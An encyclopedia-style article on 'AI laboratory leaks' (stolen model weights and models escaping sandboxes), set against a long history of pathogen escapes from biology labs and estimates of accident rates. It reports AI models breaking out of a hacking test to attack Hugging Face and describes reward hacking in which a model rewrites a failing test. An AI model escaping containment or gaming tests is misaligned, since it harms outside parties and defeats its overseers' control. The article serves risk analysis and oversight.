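# AI laboratory leaks as a source of catastrophic risk

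## What an AI laboratory leak is

An AI laboratory leak occurs when an artificial intelligence model, or something it does, gets outside its developer's boundary unintentionally or without authorisation. The term comes from microbiology, where a "lab leak" is the escape of a pathogen from the facility that studies it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train and test AI models on their own computers before offering them to the public, and some of those models can carry out cyberattacks or help with dangerous biology.

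Leaks come in two kinds. In a **weight leak**, people get a copy of the model that the developer did not mean them to have, through theft, an insider or a mistake. For example, an engineer might back up a work folder to a public file-sharing page without noticing that the folder contains the model. In a **containment failure**, a running model acts on systems outside the environment its developer set for it. Suppose a company builds a mock airline website so that a model can practise booking flights. If the model finds a way to a real airline's site and buys a ticket, containment has failed, even though the model never left the company's machines.

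### What there is to leak

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. During a training run, a large cluster of computers repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance on a huge body of text and tasks. Developers save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, partly so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a laboratory usually has to guard its checkpoints too. The weights are stored as an ordinary, though very large, computer file, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

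Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Such models are called open-weight, and their release is not a leak.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model's actions should have no outside effect. The developer gives the model a computer with files and programs, but cuts or restricts the computer's connection to everything else.

Safeguards are the measures that limit what a model does for its users. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Developers also monitor use for patterns of abuse and set rules for who may access the model. Only refusal training is built into the weights. The other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them.

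### Why the model inside is often stronger and less guarded

An internal-only model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. Every public model was internal-only first, and the laboratory is already testing the next generation while customers use the current one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the gap between internal and public models to widen. They argued that a company gains most from a very capable system by using it for AI research, and may then prefer to keep its best systems to itself, possibly for as long as it uses them.

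The gap was visible in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). Caution can also widen the gap. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse by customers, but the laboratory then has something more valuable to lose for as long as the model exists.

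Testing is one reason the model inside the laboratory is less guarded. To learn how much damage a model could do, a developer has to see it try, because a refusal reveals little about its ability. In the July test, OpenAI denied its models internet access but ran them without the safety filters that would have stopped them from attacking anything, according to Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026).

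Convenience is another reason for looser rules on internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, advises developers to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". The 2024 edition let staff and sufficiently trusted users work under access controls and monitoring, but required intensive red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to break the safeguards, for a general release. It is hard to tell how far other companies relax their rules internally. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that some use their internal systems with incomplete guardrails, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way.

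### Misuse, misalignment and catastrophe

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is when a model pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not want. A common and often harmless form is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model told to repair a program might rewrite the test the program was failing.

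Most classifications of AI risk include some version of the distinction between misuse and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control, and adds a group of systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In his account, misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

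A leak can lead to harm through either misuse or misalignment. Someone who wants to misuse a model can get hold of it, or a misaligned model can act on people and systems that its developer never meant it to affect.

Here, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more. Many authors use a different threshold, which makes their estimates hard to compare. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) used the term for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. By 2026, the company was using it for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", without giving a number.

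### The comparison with pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, which grade the containment rather than the microbe. At BSL-1, staff work at an open bench, with little more than gloves and handwashing, on microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for moderately hazardous microbes, such as *Salmonella*, and adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for any procedure that might release droplets. BSL-3 is for microbes that can kill people who breathe them in, such as the bterium that causes tuberculosis, and requires inward airflow and two sets of doors. BSL-4 is for microbes such as Ebola virus, which are often fatal and hard to treat. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

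In June 2023, three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They put leaks under organisational risks, alongside the Challenger explosion, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the 1979 accident at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which released anthrax spores and killed at least 66 people. They chose these cases to show that competent organisations have disasters even when no rival is pressing them and nobody intends harm. They blamed the Sverdlovsk release on a procedural failure and poor maintenance.

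Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that anybody can duplicate an AI model by copying a file, so a leak or hack could quickly put it beyond its developer's control. They also warned about the AI equivalent of "gain-of-function" research, which in virology means giving a pathogen new abilities in order to study them. AI researchers do something similar when they deliberately train a model to be harmful, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned that this might turn up capabilities much worse than anyone expected.

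Their example of a real AI accident, though, stayed inside the laboratory. During a code clean-up, researchers at OpenAI flipped the sign of the reward in a training run, and a model that should have learned to be helpful learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The episode is good evidence that a laboratory can make something nasty by accident, but they relied on analogy for the claim that it might also escape.

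Three months later Anthropic made the analogy company policy by introducing AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels, with stricter measures for more capable models. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, including Anthropic's Claude 2. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels.

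The policy set apart what it called containment risks, those that come from merely possessing a powerful model. Anthropic's two examples match the two kinds of leak: a thief uses a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction, or a model "autonomously escapes during internal use". (Anthropic's "containment" is therefore broader than "containment failure" as defined above, which leaves out theft.)

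Anthropic also recognized a weakness in the analogy with biosafety levels. BSL-4 laboratories hold specific pathogens that people have already studied, whereas the upper ASLs were for systems that nobody had yet built. The company compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

That weakness eventually helped lead Anthropic to rewrite the policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had used the levels in 2025, when Claude Opus 4 became its first model to launch under ASL-3 (Fortune, 2025). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the old version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required measures in place before reaching the next level. In the new version, Anthropic calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. It also separates what it will do regardless of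 its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It now uses the ASL label only for protections it maintains on existing models. This was still the position on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

A different scale is now more widely used for the security of weights. RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5 by the strength of attacker each level should stop. Anthropic now refers to SL4 when it describes the protection that the most dangerous models would probably need. Defining levels by attacker avoids part of the trouble with the ASLs, because spies and criminal gangs already exist and a developer can prepare for them without knowing exactly what its next model will be able to do.

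In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, worried about how companies use their own models internally, rather than about theft. He compared AI companies to laboratories that test pathogens. A carmaker can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without endangering anyone outside, but if a laboratory neglects something like air pressure, a pathogen may escape. Adler put AI companies in the laboratory's position because they use unreleased models to write security-critical code, possibly including the code that keeps the model contained. At a minimum, he wanted companies to log all internal use and search the logs for signs of deception.

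A reader objected that test aircraft would make a better comparison. Adler replied that he wanted to convey that a breach of containment may be irreparable, which the aircraft comparison does not do. His premise that monitoring was largely absent was weaker than his analogy, because he inferred it from how little companies had published about it. At least one company has published more since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, with separate entries for the security of weights and for sandboxing.

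After OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026, people began applying the comparison to real events as well as hypothetical ones. A newsletter post about it, *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, appeared the next day. In August, Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, wrote in the Washington Examiner that AI had already had its own "lab leaks" (*On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, 2026). He called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents and for federal rules that cover systems companies use only internally.

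Some virologists disliked the comparison. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, Rasmussen (2026) retold the year's AI escapes as a story about viruses that keep getting out of "Lab 1" and "Lab 2", while an imaginary member of the public asks with growing alarm why nobody has stepped in. She complained that virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies are left to police themselves. The piece is satire, and she is defending her own profession, but it exposes a difference that the borrowed vocabulary can hide. Biosafety levels come with outside rules and inspections, whereas Anthropic's levels were a promise the company made to itself and could rewrite. Whether AI leaks also behave like pathogen leaks once something is out is a separate question.

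### Accidents in biology laboratories that AI makes likelier

News reports that mention AI and laboratory leaks together often mean that AI could make the escape of an actual pathogen more likely, which is a different risk. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, says he most fears an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. A former senior health official adds that more laboratories now do risky research, and that AI lets people with limited experience attempt experiments with a better chance of success. The article also mentions Stanford researchers who used AI to create new viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, but it notes as a reason for doubt that such work still takes a great deal of manual labour in the laboratory.

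In that scenario what escapes is a germ, and the AI model may be a lawful public product doing what its user asked. Biosafety and limits on what public models will explain would prevent it, but better protection of weights and tighter sandboxes would not. The two risks can combine, for instance if someone steals a model, uses it to engineer a virus and then loses control of the virus. That sequence would begin with an AI laboratory leak, continue as misuse and end with a laboratory leak in the older sense.

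## How dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories

Pathogens have escaped from university laboratories, vaccine factories and at least one weapons plant. One even escaped from a BSL-4 laboratory. The cases can be compared by what the site was containing, which barrier failed, how long people took to notice and what harm followed. Some of these details are missing because the people who knew them kept quiet or because nobody ever found out.

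### Influenza, 1977

The H1N1 type of influenza disappeared from people in 1957, when a newer type replaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in north-eastern China and soon spread to the Soviet Union and then around the world. Most of those who fell ill were under about 20, too young to have been exposed to H1N1 before.

Genetic evidence suggests that the 1977 influenza virus did not return naturally. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads, so a virus that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have changed substantially. The 1977 virus was almost identical to strains that scientists had collected around 1950. The most likely explanation is that it had been stored in a freezer for most of the intervening years.

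Nobody knows which barrier failed. In *The reemergent 1977 H1N1 strain and the gain-of-function debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) considered a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial and a deliberate release as possible origins. In a laboratory accident, a worker might have caught the stored virus and passed it on. A vaccine trial could have released the virus without any breach of a laboratory. Some vaccines contain live virus that scientists have weakened, and if they had not weakened this virus enough, volunteers could have infected other people.

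Circumstantial evidence supports the vaccine explanation. In 1976 an outbreak of H1N1 at Fort Dix, an American army base, revived interest in vaccines. That April, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from the Fort Dix virus. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, they were responding to reports that several researchers outside Western Europe planned to develop and test such vaccines. The Fort Dix virus was a different H1N1 strain from the one that caused the 1977 epidemic, so the warning shows what people were working on rather than what escaped. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, add that many, though not all, of the viruses from the 1977 epidemic were sensitive to temperature, a trait typical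 of weakened vaccine strains.

The case for deliberate release is weaker. Rozo and Gronvall point out that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of scientists on biological weapons, and that influenza could incapacitate people who had no immunity to it. But the first people to fall ill were in China and the Soviet Union, which would have been strange targets for either government.

Rozo and Gronvall concluded that the virus was so similar to old strains that it probably did not arise naturally, but that the evidence could not establish how it got out. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* also favours a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus*, however, treats a laboratory escape as plausible but not the only possibility, partly because one of the virus's genes resembles that of a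 1947 strain, and such a mixture could have arisen naturally or artificially. It also argues that any laboratory responsible would have admitted it by now, which is hard to believe given that Soviet officials covered up the anthrax release two years later.

Genetic differences suggest that the virus got out about a year before anyone detected it. The Soviet Union reported the virus to the WHO in September 1977, according to Dhawan and colleagues, or in December, according to the paper on frozen sequences. Chinese reports followed in 1978. The WHO ruled out a laboratory leak in January 1978, as Pielke recounts in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*, and a year later suggested chickens as the source. Many Western scientists avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. The laboratory explanation became widely accepted only around 2009.

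The virus infected millions of people. Most young patients had a mild illness, and most of the excess deaths were among older people. Estimates of total excess deaths vary widely. The virus's descendants circulated for decades. If the virus came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, it is the clearest example of research causing a pandemic.

### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

By 1978 smallpox had stopped spreading naturally, but the University of Birmingham's medical school still kept the virus for research. That August Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above the smallpox laboratory, fell ill. Doctors took about two weeks to recognise the disease. Parker died in September. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists only Parker's death for the incident.

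An official inquiry concluded that the virus in Birmingham had come from the laboratory and suggested that it had travelled upstairs through a duct. A court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law. The laboratory was almost the only possible source, but nobody has established which route the virus took or which barrier failed.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

The military site at Sverdlovsk produced anthrax for weapons. In the usual account, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines then blew anthrax spores over the neighbourhood for several hours. Dhawan and colleagues take this account from a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet weapons programme. There is stronger evidence that people inhaled the spores, because autopsies confirmed it.

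Senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell city officials or the defence ministry in Moscow. For everyone else, the first sign was people falling ill, including workers at a nearby ceramics factory. Most victims lived or worked within four kilometres of the site, though animals died much further away. Some people became ill more than six weeks after the release.

Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article mentioned as many as a thousand. The true figure may never be known, because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

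Officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. They altered medical records, gave families false death reports and moved the start of the outbreak to an earlier date. They refused to let independent scientists investigate. In November 1979 a Russian magazine reported an explosion and a cloud of deadly bacteria, but the government continued to blame meat. In June 1980 officials told residents that illegal market stalls had sold the meat, and they had stray dogs and other animals killed. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the accident thirteen years after it happened.

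### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003 to 2004

The first SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Over the next nine months, laboratory workers in three cities caught the virus that causes it.

The first was a graduate student in Singapore who fell ill in August. The student had been working with West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory and did not know that the samples were contaminated with SARS virus. Investigators found the contamination when they examined the vials. They also found that records were poor, equipment was defective or missing, air filters were faulty and the student had too little training. The student had been in contact with 84 people, 25 of whom went into home quarantine, but nobody else caught the disease.

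The BSL-4 escape happened in December at a military research institute in Taipei. A scientist who was in a hurry to travel found a leaking bag of waste and cleaned up the spill without proper protective equipment or adequate disinfection. Before anyone knew he had SARS, he flew to a conference in Singapore, potentially exposing passengers and airline staff. The authorities recognised the infection that same month. They quarantined between 74 and 95 contacts, depending on the report, and the virus did not spread further.

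The SARS leaks in Beijing were worse, and their causes are less clear. Four people at China's National Institute of Virology caught SARS separately. Two were students who went to hospital in February 2004. One had apparently failed to kill the virus in a sample properly, which contaminated a microscope room and infected the other. Nobody had validated the solution the institute used to inactivate the virus.

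In March a third student, who did not work with SARS, developed pneumonia. How she caught it is still unknown. She travelled home by train while ill, and her mother, who looked after her, caught SARS and died. A nurse also caught it and infected five more people. Doctors identified the outbreak in April, about a month after the student became ill. By then a postdoctoral researcher at the institute had also caught the virus. Officials quarantined 747 people, or more than a thousand by unofficial counts, and the outbreak stopped at eleven cases.

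A joint report by the WHO and China left out the February infections. Antibody tests officially revealed them in May, but both students had been in hospital, so Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute already knew and had not told the investigators. If it had reported the infections in February, it might have found the fault before the third student fell ill.

### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007

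Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people, but it spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs. A public research institute and the vaccine maker Merial both kept the virus at the Pirbright site in southern England. They used a strain from 1967 that no longer circulated among animals, so investigators could trace the outbreak to the site.

A damaged pipe between Merial's plant and the institute's waste-treatment works leaked partly treated waste into the ground. Flooding and construction vehicles then carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. People on the site had long known that the pipes were damaged. Merial and the institute blamed each other, although Merial was growing the virus in batches of thousands of litres and the institute used only tiny amounts.

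Genetic evidence dates the escape to between 13 and 26 July. Britain reported the outbreak on 3 August, so detection took one to three weeks. Officials then lifted restrictions on moving livestock too early. They had missed an infected farm that linked the first cluster of cases to a second, and the disease came back in September. The outbreak infected 278 animals and led to the slaughter of 1,578. It cost an estimated £200 million, even though it reached only eight premises.

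### Anthrax at the CDC, 2014

In June 2014 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent live anthrax bacteria, which they thought were dead, to colleagues in laboratories with weaker protection. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the incident to improper inactivation, meaning that staff had tried and failed to kill the bacteria. Staff discovered the mistake about a week later. Dozens of employees may have come into contact with the live bacteria, but none became ill.

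Two other discoveries that year suggested that the incident was not isolated. Another CDC laboratory had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder virus with H5N1, a dangerous bird influenza, and sent it to the Department of Agriculture, whose laboratory discovered the mistake. Vials with labels dated from 1946 to 1964, some containing smallpox virus, also turned up in an unsecured storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. The room belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, so the problem was not confined to the CDC. None of the three failures caused an outbreak.

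### Brucella in Lanzhou, 2019

*Brucella* bacteria usually infect livestock and cause a long but rarely fatal illness in people. A state-owned factory in Lanzhou, in north-western China, was growing a weakened strain for an animal vaccine. The factory used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas still contained live bacteria. The wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods.

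The leak lasted from late July to August, but doctors did not detect the first infections until November. By the end of December, 181 people at the institute had tested positive. A year later the city had tested 68,571 residents and found 10,528 cases. It reported no deaths, but it published too little clinical data for outside researchers to tell how ill people became. Dhawan and colleagues call this the largest laboratory outbreak on record, although they also count the 1977 influenza, which was larger, as a laboratory release.

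The factory lost its licence for the vaccine. Other producers also had problems. In 2017 another *Brucella* vaccine had infected 51 people in the same province, and in December 2020 at least 61 workers tested positive at a company in Chongqing.

### The unresolved origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established that COVID-19 started with a laboratory accident, so it does not belong on a list of confirmed escapes. However, it began in a city with major coronavirus laboratories, and the WHO estimates that it has killed at least 20 million people. If an accident did cause it, that would be by far the worst laboratory accident in history.

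The fullest international review is the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by a panel of 27 experts. The panel found that most of the published evidence supports an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It also found important gaps. The closest known bat viruses are too different to be the direct source, and researchers have not confirmed which animal might have carried the virus to people. The Huanan market in Wuhan helped spread the disease early on, but the first infection may have happened elsewhere.

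The panel lacked the information it needed to judge whether the virus had escaped in a laboratory accident. The WHO had asked China for the health records of laboratory staff and for documents on safety at the Wuhan laboratories, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. When it released the report, the WHO (2025) said that China had not provided the requested information about work and safety there. The panel therefore said it could neither rule out an accident nor prove one. It found no evidence that an engineered virus had escaped from a laboratory, or that imported frozen food had brought the virus to Wuhan.

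Three members of the panel asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth made the same request and resigned. In February 2026, however, 23 of the original 27 members repeated the main findings in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*. They wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that it is uncertain when, where or how the virus reached people.

The American government has taken a much firmer position. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. On 18 June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, published hundreds of pages of documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Anthony Fauci led the American institute for infectious diseases during the pandemic.

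One of the declassified COVID-19 files, a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that conditions in Wuhan could have allowed an altered coronavirus to escape by accident. This does not show that one did. According to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, the assessment gave equal weight to a laboratory origin and a natural one, and the intelligence agencies remain divided. By January 2025 the FBI leaned towards a laboratory-related origin, as did the Department of Energy and the CIA, both with low confidence. The National Intelligence Council and four other agencies had leaned towards an animal origin, also with low confidence.

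Dhawan and colleagues listed features of past outbreaks that they attributed to laboratories, such as an unusual strain, an odd location or a slow official response. COVID-19 shares several of them. But the list was not checked against a set of natural outbreaks, so it is hard to know how unusual those features are. Governments are slow to admit natural epidemics too, for example. Dhawan and colleagues say that the features cannot establish where an outbreak came from, and that no direct evidence supports a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19.

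### Recurring causes

Mistakes in following procedures are the most commonly cited cause of laboratory incidents. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that attributed 69% of incidents from 2000 to 2021 to procedural errors by staff. Laboratories can share the blame for such errors. The scientist in Taipei broke the rules, but his laboratory ran shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting incidents. Students may also be badly prepared. In one survey that Garbuglia and colleagues describe, 43% of students answered questions about laboratory ventilation correctly, compared with 69% of laboratory workers.

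When equipment is badly maintained, somebody often knows about the danger in advance. Workers at Sverdlovsk had complained about clogged filters and missed maintenance checks before the release, and the pipes at Pirbright had been in poor condition for years. Both were partly failures of management, because the people who noticed the faults either could not get them fixed or did not try.

Mistakes about what a sample contains are especially dangerous because they can defeat several barriers at once. Staff who think a pathogen is dead will carry it out of the secure area themselves. The most harmful example in the United States came in April 1955, when the California company Cutter Laboratories released about 120,000 doses of polio vaccine in which some of the virus was still alive, although the vaccine had passed the required safety tests. The infections left 164 people severely paralysed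 and killed ten, including some who had caught polio from a vaccinated child.

Incompletely inactivated virus may also have caused a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease of horses and people. The epidemic infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a strain in a local laboratory's diagnostic test material, which was supposed to be inactivated but had previously been found to contain live virus. However, almost the same virus caused outbreaks far from any such laboratory between 2000 and 2003, which led some of the researchers who had proposed a laboratory origin to reconsider it.

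Staff sometimes handle a different pathogen from the one they think they have, as happened in Singapore. In 2004 and 2005, an organiser of quality tests sent thousands of laboratories samples of H2N2, a type of influenza that had not circulated since 1968. People born after that year had no immunity to it. Manheim and Lewis record no infections, but the recipients had no reason to take special care until the CDC and the WHO told them to destroy the samples.

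Many laboratory infections can't be traced to a known accident. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* (Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell, 2018) found that the cause was unknown in 14 of the 27 reports it collected. A laboratory that waits for someone to report a spill or a needle injury would miss such infections. The Beijing student's case was even harder to detect because her own work gave doctors no reason to suspect SARS. Regular health checks would catch some of these infections, provided that they include people who work near a pathogen as well as those who handle it.

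Concealing an escape gives the pathogen more time to spread and lets other laboratories repeat the mistake. Manheim and Lewis point out that workers may hide accidents for fear of blame, laboratories for fear of losing their funding, and governments for fear of embarrassment. In 1955 polio vaccine made by the American company Wyeth caused 37 cases of the disease, and the report was kept from health authorities and the public. In 2004 three people at Boston University caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, and the university did not report the infections properly. Most accidents also go unreported in journals. Only three of the 71 events on Manheim and Lewis's list appeared in an earlier review of medical papers.

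Strict reporting rules may help limit misinformation about a leak. Countries must notify the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming a disease such as foot-and-mouth, and a late report can bring an immediate trade ban. The WHO's regulations for human diseases allow 48 hours and carry no tangible penalty, according to Dhawan and colleagues. They think the stricter rules for animal diseases are one reason so little misinformation spread during the Pirbright outbreak, although Merial and the institute still blamed each other for the leak.

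## How often pathogens escape and what one escape could cost

There is no worldwide system for reporting laboratory accidents. Anyone who wants to count them has to search journals, news reports and available official records, so the total depends heavily on where they look.

### What the counts include

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched a medical database and three online collections of incident reports. They found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. The infections came from 51 pathogens. They separately counted 16 escapes. In 12 of these, the pathogen left the facility's containment altogether, and in the other four it got past the first barrier, such as a ventilated cabinet, but not the last.

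The two figures are easy to confuse. Garbuglia and colleagues, for example, describe the 309 as incidents of both kinds. The finding that procedural errors caused about 69% of cases also applies only to the infected people. Blacksell and colleagues attributed ten of the 16 escapes to procedural errors and one, the Pirbright leak, to engineering. They gave no cause for the other five.

Most of the 309 infections were fairly mundane. A single type of *Salmonella* caused half of them, and 109 of those came from one American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three infections involved pathogens from the most dangerous risk group. More than three-quarters of the infections were in the United States, probably more because so much research happens there and leaves a public record than because its laboratories are unusually careless.

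A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found far more cases. It covered 2000 to 2024 and analysed 250 reports of 712 human cases. The three extra years are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the earlier total probably left out many publicly reported cases.

The 71 events that Manheim and Lewis listed for 1975 to 2016 are not comparable with either total. They included only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, which ruled out most of the *Salmonella* cases. But they also counted deliberate attacks, infected animals, missing specimens and exposures that made nobody ill. They found events by following references from one list or news story to the next, not by searching systematically.

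The dates on their list show how much a count depends on access to records. Of the 71 events, 28 fall between 2003 and 2006. A group called the Sunshine Project had asked many American universities for their accident records from about that time, and some complied. Manheim and Lewis think earlier events are scarce mainly because the records are missing. But research on dangerous pathogens also expanded after the anthrax attacks of 2001, so part of the increase may be real.

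The most systematic figures come from the United States, where laboratories must report any theft, loss or release of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government controls because they could seriously threaten health. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) cites 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010, or about 90 a year. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else.

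### Why the counts are too low

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. In Belgium, only three laboratory infections had been made public, none of them with a high-risk pathogen. In an anonymous survey that Manheim and Lewis describe, laboratory workers there reported another 74 to 95 over five years, including 19 to 26 with high-risk pathogens such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies.

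The gap is smaller in Canada, which has a national notification scheme. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, described nine infections in six years, while Blacksell and colleagues had found three Canadian cases in more than two decades.

Secrecy can hide many laboratory infections. Manheim and Lewis recount that researchers who later examined medical records from the American biological weapons programme found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. Until then, the public had known of only a few, all fatal.

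Some laboratory infections go unnoticed. Routine blood tests occasionally find antibodies in workers who never felt ill, and a laboratory that does not run such tests would miss those cases. When a disease is already common locally, it is also hard to tell whether a worker caught it in the laboratory or elsewhere.

Under-reporting does not mean that laboratories are getting more dangerous. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Peng, Bilal and Iqbal, 2018) cites British surveys in which the infection rate fell from 82.7 per 100,000 person-years in 1988–1989 to 16.2 in 1994–1995. Those surveys recorded how many people were at risk, but many others give only the number of infections, which is not enough to calculate a rate.

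### The missing denominator

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the amount of laboratory work, which is often measured in laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year). But nobody knows how many laboratories there are. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one study that found 3,515 BSL-3 and 110 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide. Another project counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories, including some still under construction, and the WHO counted 43. Even for the United States, estimates of the number of BSL-4 laboratories in 2008 ranged from 5 to 12.

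The choice of unit can matter even more. Ron Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* gives the figures behind the American select-agent reports. From 2004 to 2010, an average of 292 laboratories held select agents, and about 10,000 people a year were authorized to work with them. Over seven years, that makes 2,044 laboratory-years and 70,000 person-years. Four of the eleven infections happened at BSL-3, which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year, or 0.006% per person-year. Both rates are too low for BSL-3 because the denominators include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, and the separate figures are not public.

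Many people with permission to enter a laboratory rarely do so. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), an American government institute, recorded the hours people worked in its BSL-3 laboratories instead of counting everyone with permission. It had three infections in 634,500 hours between 1982 and 2003, or about one per 100 full-time years of work. That rate is roughly 170 times the rate per person with permission. Older and laxer practices may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from counting people who rarely enter.

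### An estimate of the cost

In 2011 and 2012, Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and another group altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 has killed around 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. The experiments started a long argument about whether the research was worth the risk. In 2014 the US government paused funding for work that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible.

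Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and showed how one might estimate the risk. They multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection starts a pandemic and by the number of people the pandemic would kill. The same method could be applied to a leak from an AI laboratory if the inputs were available.

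For the first input, they used the 0.2% from the select-agent data. For the second, they took a range of 5% to 60% from several models of how influenza spreads. To estimate deaths, they assumed the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
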